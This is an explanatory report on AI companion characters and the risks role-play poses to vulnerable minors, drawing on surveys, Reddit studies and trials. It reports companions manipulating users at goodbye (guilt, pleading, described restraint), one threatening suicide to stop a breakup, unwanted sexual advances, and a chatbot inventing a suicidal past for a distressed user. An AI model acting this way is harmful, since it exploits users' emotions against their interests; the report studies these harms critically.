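# Protecting vulnerable minors in role-play with emotionally realistic AI characters

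## How AI characters are made and which young people use them

An AI character, or persona, is a chatbot instructed to speak as a particular person or figure, with a name, a set of traits and a way of talking. People type or speak to it, often while playing a part in a story. Some characters come from films, games or cartoons. Others are invented friends, partners or teachers, and a single "character" can be a whole cast. A companion app is a service mainly for ongoing social or emotional conversation with such characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) reports that Character.AI, which opened in 2021, has more than 20 million monthly users and over 10 million characters. On Replika, another large companion app, each user talks to one companion. General assistants such as ChatGPT will also play a character on request. Many users of these systems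 are under 18, and some are already lonely, ill or grieving when they start.

### The parts of a character

Every character runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. The same model can play a pirate in one chat and a chemistry tutor in the next because it receives different text beforehand. Each time the user sends a message, the service combines the character's written instructions, some stored memories, the recent conversation and the new message into one long document. The model then continues that document with the character's next line.

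Developers can also build a persona by further training, which changes the model itself. According to *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), training produces a more faithful character than written instructions do, but it takes a lot of data and computing power, while written instructions take minutes. Character.AI relies on written instructions, so anyone who can type a paragraph can publish a character.

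Platforms split those instructions into fields, some of which are displayed to users but don't affect the character's behavior. Storychat, a role-play platform, tells character creators that the profile biography has no effect on how a character performs. The description has the largest effect, followed by the first message, and the scenario and example dialogue also affect the performance. The example below, an invented clock repairer called Ines, shows roughly what each field does.

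| Part | What the creator writes | What it tends to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and traits | Ines, 19, repairs clocks in a harbour town. Patient, nosy, hates being rushed. | She asks follow-up questions and grumbles if the user hurries her. |
| Backstory | Learned the trade from her grandfather. Failed her first apprenticeship exam. | If the user mentions a bad test result, she may bring up her own. |
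| Scenario | A rainy evening. The user has come in with a broken watch. | The shop, the rain and the watch keep turning up in the replies. |
| Example dialogue | "Give it here. No, the other hand, you'll drop it." | Short, bossy sentences. |
| First message | *Ines looks up from the bench.* "We're shut. What's wrong with it?" | The story opens here, and the model picks up the habit of putting gestures in italics. |
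| Keyword memory | Lighthouse: Ines has not been there since the storm. | Nothing, until somebody types "lighthouse". |

The backstory row, which gives the character's invented life history, matters most for what follows. The model may compare Ines's exam with the user's without being instructed to, because such a reply is a likely continuation of a conversation about exams. The table leaves out much of Ines's life. If the user asks whether she has a brother, the model will usually invent one, and he remains part of her story for as long as he stays in the text. So a backstory can come from the creator beforehand or from the model during the chat.

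On Character.AI, the model may have to invent much of a character. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected the pages of about three million characters. Besides a short subtitle and an opening message, creators can add a long description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. Only 33% of the pages displayed a long description, and 4% displayed a definition. Creators who do write a full history may be advised to make it sad. The *Character Creation Comprehensive Guide* from Caveduck, another character platform, recommends adding traumatic events, such as the death of a daughter, for emotional complexity.

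Memory needs separate machinery, since a model can read only so much text at once and a long role-play eventually outgrows that limit. One remedy is to keep certain facts permanently in the instructions. The other is retrieval, which in a typical system goes like this:

1. The service condenses parts of the conversation into short notes, such as "the user has a maths exam on Friday".
2. It saves the notes outside the conversation.
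3. When a new message arrives, it searches the notes for ones that share a keyword with the message or resemble it in meaning.
4. It pastes the best matches into the document that the model is about to continue.

Deng and colleagues built a research platform that imitates Character.AI and combines permanent persona memory with retrieval. According to Blockchain News, Character.AI's 2026 memory tools let users pin key messages so they persist in later chats, and automatically collect facts about a character's relationships and history. Ines can therefore ask about Friday's exam a week after the user mentioned it, but she can miss something much more serious if the search fails to match the user's words.

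### Who writes the characters

Companies write some characters, or supply a basic companion for the user to customise, as Replika does. On Character.AI, other users write most of the characters. Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English-language opening messages by around a million creators and, at a cautious estimate, linked roughly one character in four to the fandom of a particular show, game or book. The plots ranged from arranged marriages and toxic relationships to play with gender expression. The messages often cast the person chatting as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures in the scene. When a teenager picks a character from the site's listings, a stranger has already written the character's role and part of the teenager's.

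Young people also create characters themselves. Blake and colleagues studied the official Character.AI server on Discord, a chat platform, where newcomers post introductions. Half of the 4,172 people sampled gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Among the 2,110 who said they were under 18, 59% had made at least one character. One 13-year-old had built a summer camp, and a 14-year-old who loved theatre had built a troupe of travelling actors. Another 14-year-old used characters for role-play and venting, and added that "sometimes I created chaos with them". The researchers sorted the characters into seven types, including Soother, Narrator, Trickster and Mirror. People who join the server are keener than the average user, so 59% is a poor estimate for teenagers in general. The data also predate November 2025, when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

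Users can also write a part for themselves, using a feature that gives the model a description of the person the character is talking to. A 15-year-old may play a vampire prince, or may use their own name and describe their own troubles.

### What makes a character emotionally realistic

Much of a character's emotional realism comes from a few cues, such as claiming to have feelings. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, gave two examples in an interview for *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025): "I dream about you" and "I think we're soulmates". A character may also express worries of its own. Lee and Joseph review research in which some Replika users took this as a sign of a balanced relationship, while others felt they had acquired a troubled companion to look after.

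Remembered details are different because they are often true. When a character asks a user how the maths exam went, the exam was real, and a friend might well have asked the same question. Pet names and a private way of talking can develop during a chat or come from the example dialogue. Described gestures give the character a body, as when a line in italics has Ines put down her screwdriver and pull up a chair. Voice adds tone and timing, and Character.AI has introduced characters that speak, sing and move on video. Blake and colleagues note that this makes them accessible to children who cannot yet type.

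OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit many of these cues. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026) reports that the rules tell the model not to suggest that it has personal feelings for the young user, imply a physical presence or claim consciousness.

### Companion apps and general assistants

On a companion app, the character already exists when the user arrives, with a picture and an opening line, and it stays the same from day to day. Deng and colleagues define role-play companions by this persistence, together with memory of the user and emotionally responsive conversation. Blake and colleagues report that Character.AI has also sent users emails from new characters to draw them into more chats. A general assistant, by contrast, has to be asked to play a character, and in a new chat it will normally be an assistant again.

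Memory used to separate companions from general assistants more clearly than it does now. OpenAI offers a memory feature for ChatGPT that draws on past chats, so an assistant can also ask about last week's exam. Their behaviour overlaps too. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) argues for judging systems by how they act in conversation rather than by product type, because a general chatbot can become a companion in private. Some evidence for this view comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group within Common Sense Media, a US organisation that researches and rates children's media. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. The teen version refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person.

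The distinction between companion apps and assistants is still useful for deciding who is responsible for what. The operator of a companion app chose to offer a persistent character and can change it, while an assistant's developer has to anticipate roles that users will make up on the spot.

### How many young people use them

The most recent broad survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used an AI chatbot at some point. The share rose with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. These figures cover all chatbots, of which ChatGPT was by far the most popular, and the survey gives no separate figure for companion apps.

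The main survey of companion use is a year older. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, also for Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Their widely reported finding that 72% had used an AI companion relies on a broad definition. It includes anyone who had tried one once, and the questionnaire told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude counted if they used it as a companion. In a third survey, *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) from the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 US teenagers about chatbots in the autumn of 2025.

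| Survey | Have used | Use regularly | Emotional use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, ages 9–17, March 2026 | 67% (any chatbot) | 52% at least weekly (any AI, including search summaries) | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems; 13% do so at least weekly |
| McClain and colleagues, ages 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% (any chatbot) | About 30% daily | 12% have sought emotional support or advice |
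| Robb and Mann, ages 13–17, April–May 2025 | 72% (companions, broadly defined) | 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily | 12% use companions for emotional or mental health support |

The 37% in the last column is a share of children who use AI, equivalent to about 32% of all children. It can also include children who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot once but don't rely on it for support. That probably explains much of the gap with the 12% in the two teen surveys, though use may also have grown between surveys. In Robb and Mann's survey, only 12% of teenagers used AI companions for role-play, and 8% used them for romantic or flirtatious exchanges.

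Most young people rely on other people more than on AI. In the 2025 survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with their friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. In the 2026 survey, only 5% of children would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. But among children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, 16% would go to a chatbot first.

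### Which minors are vulnerable, and why adolescence matters

From here on, a vulnerable minor means a person under 18 with a raised risk of harm, for example through depression, isolation, bereavement, abuse or earlier self-harm. Researchers define the group in different ways. In a British survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, the organisation Internet Matters counted children as vulnerable if they receive special educational support or need professional help for a physical or mental health condition. Of these children, 50% said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all children surveyed.

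That definition is easy to apply because it relies on official records and diagnoses, but it misses a child whose father died last month or whose abuse nobody has reported. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) uses broader categories, including teenagers who struggle with their mental health, those going through major life events, and boys, whom it describes as more prone to technology dependence. Vasan lists depression, anxiety, attention deficit disorder, bipolar disorder and susceptibility to psychosis. Many of these factors can change within weeks, and a service that has only a user's age will not detect any of them.

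Age matters in its own right. Adolescents are working out who they are, increasingly among peers and less with their parents. According to Neugnot-Cerioli's review of the developmental research, sensitivity to reward and emotion tends to mature before the brain systems that support impulse control and long-term planning. Teenagers can reason well in calm conditions, but they are more likely to take risks when emotions are strong or other people's approval is at stake. Vasan makes a similar point and adds that although young people know the companions are fantasy, the companions "really feel like friends".

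Friendship at this age also often involves embarrassment and disagreement. Neugnot-Cerioli considers this friction useful because teenagers adjust when a friend reacts unexpectedly. A character that is always available and nearly always agreeable offers less of that practice. The underlying studies mostly observed teenagers among other people, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on the effects of these systems lags behind their spread. The same sensitivity to feedback could also help a teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with a character and then has it.

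## How role-play builds attachment

A teenager who has exchanged one message with a character has no relationship with it. After weeks of nightly conversation, some teenagers describe the same character as a friend, a partner or a parent, and feel guilty about leaving it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, trace this change to three properties of companion chatbots:

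- **Contingent communication:** the replies fit what the user has just written.
- **Relational continuity:** earlier conversations carry over into later ones.
- **Perceived subjectivity:** the character seems to be a someone, with feelings and a point of view.

Together these properties make users feel that the character responds to them as a partner would, which the researchers call perceived reciprocity. Older media had only some of these properties. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but can't answer the reader. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could answer but had no lasting biography or shared history with the user.

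### The evidence from Reddit

Namvarpour and colleagues developed this account from posts on Reddit, a discussion site. They collected 895,600 public posts from 260 communities where people discuss AI, and then narrowed them down:

1. A keyword search for signs of attachment, distress and overuse left 9,884 posts.
2. A language model judged which of these a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written, using clues such as a stated age, exams or parents' rules. That left 6,511.
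3. The researchers removed duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones, which left 5,608.
4. The model picked out passages about matters such as dependence, loneliness and coping. The researchers kept a passage only if it matched the post word for word. This produced 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

Software then grouped the quotations by topic, and two researchers read and labelled the groups. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts the model labelled as a teenager's had the same label in the test set (precision 0.954). The model found only 74% of the posts with that label (recall 0.740). Nobody verified the posters' ages.

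The sample is also skewed towards dependence and distress, because people who post about their chatbot use on Reddit are not typical users, and both the keyword search and the choice of quotations favoured such cases. The posts are useful for learning what attachment feels like and how it develops, but they can't show how common it is.

Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, studied posts about AI on r/teenagers, a more general forum, from January 2023 to July 2026. These posts made up about 1% of the forum in 2026. Of the 11,083 posts that Zhu could classify, 37% concerned everyday and social uses, such as getting advice or editing something to share. The share about companionship shrank over the period.

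### Replies that fit the moment

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells Ines, the fictional clock repairer, that she has failed her maths exam and is afraid to tell her mother. Ines's reply will probably mention the exam, the mother and the fear, and it will arrive within seconds, even at two in the morning. If the girl writes back that her mother will shout, the next reply will respond to that.

To her, this feels like attention. One poster in the Reddit study valued getting support without "waiting for permission, an appointment, or another person to become available". Another found it easier to confide because no real person was there to judge. Both are paraphrases, because the researchers reworded the posts to protect the people who wrote them. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that such support particularly appeals to teenagers, who still need help but want more independence from adults.

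Confiding can then strengthen the bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on a long-standing theory in social psychology that people grow closer by sharing personal information, and share more as they grow closer.

However, the replies are based only on the text of the chat, so the model can't detect that the girl is crying unless she types it. Sometimes the replies don't fit even the text, as when posters told a character to stop and it continued making unwanted sexual advances.

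### A shared past

The following week, Ines asks whether the girl has told her mother. The question comes from a stored note, but to the girl it may seem that Ines has been thinking about her and that the two now have a history.

That history is easily lost, and users often maintain it themselves. One poster kept reminding a character that kept forgetting. Others wrote biographies or copied old conversations into a new account. Stored facts don't always preserve the character, because a new model may write differently. One poster wanted the old character back, including "its recognizable wording, emojis, and excited punctuation".

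Memory may matter less than these accounts suggest. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking for some participants and cooler for others. Only some participants had a version that could draw on past chats.

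Participants clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it had little or no effect on most measures. Warmth had more effect, and it made even chatbots without memory seem more personalised, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't choose a character or build a story with it over months, so the trial may understate the effect of memory in a long role-play.

Users may also transfer part of their relationship with one chatbot to another. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their view of it had moved closer to their view of their own companion. But a poster in the Reddit study who could have rebuilt a character on another service said it would not feel like the same companion. Perhaps the habit of relating to a chatbot transfers more easily than affection for a particular one.

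### The appearance of a someone

A steady personality and emotional language make it easy to imagine a person behind the replies. Disagreement can have the same effect, since a character that refuses or negotiates seems less like a servant. When Ines grumbles at being hurried, she may seem more real than a character who agrees to everything.

Even an ordinary assistant can give this impression. One teenager in Zhu's study wrote that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and asked whether such systems were gaining consciousness. In the British trial, warmer models moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They also raised ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 11 points and belief that it is conscious by 5, although most participants still rejected that belief.

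The impression breaks when the character acts out of role, such as when a character created as a parent starts to flirt. Too much warmth can also break it. In the trial, attachment peaked with moderately warm models, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that too much emotional display, or claims to have lived a life, may put people off. A companion app can therefore produce attachment without extreme behaviour.

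### Why knowing that it is artificial doesn't prevent guilt

One poster felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Knowing that a chatbot is not real doesn't necessarily prevent such feelings. Hwang and colleagues review experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which people were polite to computers out of habit, without thinking of them as human. Neugnot-Cerioli describes teenagers who think both that the chatbot is not a person and that it feels like someone.

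De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation for the sense of obligation. Psychologists distinguish between attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, and caregiving, which leads them to comfort others who seem upset. A character that listens to the girl's fears appeals to her need for attachment, and if Ines then says that the shop is lonely without her, this also appeals to her caregiving. Leaving would then mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need her. The explanation fits the posts well, but De Freitas presents it as a theory whose predictions researchers still have to test.

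Grief is easier to explain, because the girl has lost something real. She may know that Ines never existed and still miss the nightly conversation, the private jokes and the way Ines wrote. De Freitas cites a study in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and expected to mourn only a pet more than the companion. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. These were active users of a companion app, so the study is weak evidence about people who try a character once.

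All this limits what a notice saying "this is an AI" can achieve. It corrects the mistaken belief that the character is human, but many attached users don't believe that.

### Which adolescents prefer a warmer chatbot

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how much warmth appeals to younger adolescents. The study recruited 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations of almost equal length, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

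In the relational version, the chatbot talks like a friend. It says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" and tells the student it is proud of them for planning to speak up. In the transparent version, it is kind but explains that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it mentions what many students go through. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group.

| | Adolescents | Parents, choosing for their child |
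| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the relational style | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Preferred the transparent style | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Liked both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the adolescents. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.62 and to the transparent one at 2.83. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like and trustworthy. It scored higher for helpfulness too, but that difference could be due to chance.

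Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. They also had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both styles. Depression did not clearly differ. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style may especially attract vulnerable adolescents.

The anxiety scores should be interpreted with some caution. The relational group scored 51, close to the average of 50 for young people. The transparent group scored 45, which is less anxious than is typical for their age, and it included only about 35 adolescents.

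The participants' preference for the warm version also doesn't establish that it causes harm. They read someone else's conversation instead of talking to either chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure reliance or follow anyone over time. A lonely child might prefer the warm version because it would help, because it would draw the child away from other people, or both. But the experiment shows that designers can make a chatbot feel closer to adolescents by changing its wording while keeping the advice much the same.

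### Characters that protest when the user leaves

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, especially after a long conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations per app. Each time, the model exchanged four rounds of messages with a character and then said it was leaving.

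Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained some form of emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

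| Reply to the goodbye | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claim of neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
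| Hint at something untold | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |

The hint kept people talking through curiosity, and the other tactics worked partly through anger, as people wrote back to object. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. One person reassured the chatbot with "You take care of yourself too".

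In a separate experiment, adults read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The hint made them no more likely to want to quit the app or complain about it than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective tactic was therefore also one of the least likely to provoke a backlash.

De Freitas and colleagues link the tactics to business models that reward time spent in the app, but the audit can't establish intent. Users write many of the characters on these platforms, and a model trained on fiction may produce a clingy farewell that no one requested. The result for Flourish does show that a companion app can avoid such replies.

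Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the experiment, which seems to conflict with the Reddit posts. But the adults in the experiment had known the chatbot for 15 minutes, while the posters were describing characters that mattered to them. When told of a long absence, one poster's character acted as though it was upset and did not want the user to go.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) found similar behaviour in established relationships. They interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, and neither this study nor the goodbye experiments included minors. De Freitas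 expects adolescents, whose impulse control is still developing, to be more susceptible.

### What users gain and what it costs them

Comfort is the benefit with the most experimental support, mainly from studies of adults. De Freitas reviews research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of use, the companion reduced loneliness each day, but the effect did not build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. That is an important benefit if they are right, but the survey can't show what would have happened without the app.

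The comfort of a chatbot can also crowd out other parts of life. Posters in the Reddit study described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One kept choosing the chatbot over revising for exams. Grades alone would not have revealed the problem for another, who did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were preoccupied with the chatbot during lessons.

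Rehearsal is the second main benefit. De Freitas cites Robb and Mann's finding that 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions. One poster practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. The risk is that the practice replaces the conversation it was meant to prepare for, or sets a standard that people can't meet. Another poster said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, and real people now had a harder time meeting their expectations.

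The psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues, two of them high school students, raise both concerns in an article summarised in Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. Like Neugnot-Cerioli, they value difficult conversations as practice, and add that constant validation may lead teenagers to expect the same from friends and partners. They argue from what psychologists know about adolescence, and Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of their digital interactions.

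Characters also give young people a private place to explore who they are. One poster found it less awkward to try out different pronouns in a chat than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Others used invented scenes to approach painful experiences indirectly. Ha and colleagues expect AI support to be most valuable to teenagers with few alternatives, including those who are rural, disabled, LGBTQIA+ or have little access to counselling. A character that discourages other relationships could also do the most damage to these teenagers.

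Users can enjoy a chatbot's support and still recognize its limits. After repeatedly seeking support from chatbots, a teenager in Zhu's study felt praised and appreciated but decided that "it's just artificial connection".

The British trial measured something similar in adults. At first, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but after a month the gap was 4 points. Even so, they were sadder when conversations with the warm models ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warm models did not improve their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cool one.

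## When a character's story mirrors the user's life

A mirrored backstory is a character's life history that closely resembles the user's own, with the same loss, illness, abuse or family conflict. Ines, the fictional clock repairer, once failed an exam, so she has a mild form of mirrored backstory when she talks to a girl who has failed one too. When the shared trouble is a parent's death or an eating disorder, the resemblance may comfort a young user or deepen their distress.

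No published experiment appears to have varied how closely a character's life matches that of a user under 18. The evidence consists of one small trial with adults, accounts from users whose ages are mostly unknown, and research on news reports, films, friendships and therapy.

### How a mirrored backstory arises

Users write some of these backstories themselves. Platforms let people describe the character, their own role or both, so a boy whose parents are divorcing can create a friend in the same position. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit. Some posters played a "self-insert", a version of themselves with a few changes, such as the power to make hot dogs appear. Others avoided using their real names because they feared that someone they knew would find the chats.

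Other users look for a character that already fits. Before their field study, Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adults in Australia who used role-play companions, excluding anyone with a serious mental health condition. One had chosen a character for "matching my emotional vibe" while feeling down. Another said a character was "like a mirror to my feelings" and changed characters as those feelings changed. These users matched characters to their mood and temperament more than to their biography. A bereaved teenager who searches a character site for "grief" could find a character whose story is much closer to their own.

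Memory can create a resemblance that nobody planned. If a girl has mentioned her mother's drinking, a stored note about it may later reach the model along with the character's description, and the model may give the character a similar past. Memory can also help. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees said that a character drew on their history and reconnected them with a calmer time.

The model can also claim a shared experience on the spot. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instructed three language models to answer posts by people caring for relatives with dementia as a peer would. Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote "I've been there too". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generally avoided such claims and wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings". Google's medical model, MedGemma, mostly described the person's feelings back to them. The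 models were small and gave single replies, and the researchers don't report how often each one claimed an experience. Still, the differences suggest that a developer can reduce false claims without making a chatbot cold.

Some characters imitate a real person from the user's life. About 1% of the posts in Ma and colleagues' study were about characters based on a dead person or pet. One user had recreated a girlfriend who had died, knew the character was not her, and took comfort in hearing things she would have said. Researchers have written much less about characters based on an abuser or a crush. A character based on an abuser might let a teenager finally answer back, or it might repeat the abuse. A character based on a crush may agree to things the real person has never agreed to.

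Rules on what creators may write can't prevent every similarity between a character's story and a user's life, because memory and improvisation add to the character's past during the chat.

### A trial of a chatbot with the user's illness

The closest experiment is by Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*. They built two chatbots for people with eating disorders. RecoveryTeller claimed to have recovered from an eating disorder, while WellnessBot was a mentor with no such past. Both used GPT-4 and had access to each participant's preferred coping strategies. RecoveryTeller told a short story from its invented recovery, then offered advice based on that story.

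The researchers first gave both chatbots 73 posts from a Reddit forum on eating disorders. The replies contained similar amounts of emotional support and information, but RecoveryTeller described a personal experience in 68 of its replies, compared with at most one of WellnessBot's.

Then 26 women aged 18 to 39 used each chatbot for ten days, in random order, with at least four days in between. The researchers told them beforehand that the recovery story was simulated. Afterwards the women compared the two chatbots.

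| | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| More emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| More willing to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| More informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| More trusted | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Preferred overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The shared illness seems to have made the women feel closer to the chatbot without making most of them trust it more. They also exchanged fewer message pairs with RecoveryTeller (1,022) than with WellnessBot (1,295). However, over the ten days, use of WellnessBot fell significantly for 12 women, and use of RecoveryTeller for only 6.

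The trial can't show that the resemblance itself created the bond. RecoveryTeller had a personal history and WellnessBot had none, so perhaps any personal history would have had the same effect. A third chatbot with an unrelated history, such as recovering from a broken leg, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Choi and colleagues also took precautions that a companion app may lack. They prohibited RecoveryTeller from mentioning weights or other triggering numbers, and two of them checked the conversations every day.

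Kim and colleagues, who did study adolescents, varied warmth instead. Neither of their chatbots claimed to have been ignored by classmates itself.

### Identification and imitation

People often identify with someone whose situation resembles their own, and they may then adopt that person's way of responding. Most of the evidence on how this affects suicide comes from studies of the media. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) pooled studies of news reports about celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by an average of 13% afterward. Identification is one of the main explanations for this rise, though the studies didn't observe individual readers.

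Stories of coping may have the opposite effect. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2010) compared 497 Austrian press reports with suicide rates in the areas where people read them. Reports about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them were associated with lower suicide rates. The researchers called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who decides against suicide when three boys remind him of another way out. A later review of randomised trials found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people.

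If AI characters work in a similar way, a story would influence users more when it resembles their lives, and whether that influence helps would depend largely on how the character copes. RecoveryTeller provides some evidence that a character who copes can help. One woman said the chatbot's recovery made her think, "maybe I can get through it too". But such a character can also discourage users. Another woman felt "a sense of distance and even deprivation" because the chatbot had recovered and she had not.

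An editor can also check the fixed text of a news report, whereas a character's past can change with each question. One participant told the chatbot RecoveryTeller at dawn that she often felt she wanted to die, and asked whether it had ever felt the same. It replied that it had often felt that way and that music and writing had helped. It invited her to keep talking to it and, in the published extract, did not suggest that she contact a person.

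The reply is hard to classify. It described coping, as the media research would recommend, and she seemed to find it reassuring. But the chatbot answered a question from someone in distress by inventing a suicidal past. The researchers had banned triggering details, but the ban didn't prevent this. They reported no replies during the trial that were life-threatening or encouraged self-harm.

### Confiding in someone who confides back

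When one person reveals something private, the other often reveals something in return. This can happen with chatbots too. In experiments that Goel and colleagues review, even a single disclosure by a chatbot led users to share more deeply. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) compared different kinds of disclosure in conversations about films. Participants felt closer to the chatbot when it shared emotions than when it shared facts about itself. Some were surprised by claims that could hardly be true of a chatbot, such as that it had been stuck at home for a week during the pandemic.

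A character whose backstory mirrors the user's life confides about what the user may find hardest to discuss, rather than a safe subject such as a film. This can help a teenager who has told nobody about their own experience, but it can also draw out more than they wanted to say.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed parents and specialists in developmental psychology about this kind of risk, using extracts from Character.AI conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. Some interviewees thought remarks such as "you are just like me" could hook users into an unhealthy attachment. They also thought a character could more easily upset young people who had experienced trauma or bullying, or push them into revealing things they didn't want to share. These are informed opinions about short extracts, and the researchers didn't measure what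 happened to the young people who had the conversations.

Mutual confiding can also turn into shared rumination, in which two people go over the same problem repeatedly without resolving it. Rose and colleagues (2007), in *Prospective associations of co-rumination with friendship and emotional adjustment*, followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who ruminated more with a friend later reported closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Boys who did so reported closer friendships without the rise in symptoms. The study concerns human friends, so applying it to characters is an inference.

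There are reasons to expect the pattern with characters too. A friend eventually gets tired, changes the subject or has to go to bed. A character with the same trouble has a reason within the story to keep returning to it, and may bring it up again if it remembers earlier chats. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees described a chat in which a character without a matching past still kept affirming a teenager's wish to go back to an ex, despite clear risks.

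### The feeling of being uniquely understood

One woman said of the chatbot RecoveryTeller, "It feels like it shares the same emotions I'm going through." Another found its empathy deeper and more comforting than what she got from a therapist. Both knew they were talking to a chatbot. Many participants assumed its stories drew on the experiences of real people who had recovered, and Choi and colleagues suggest this assumption made the stories feel authentic.

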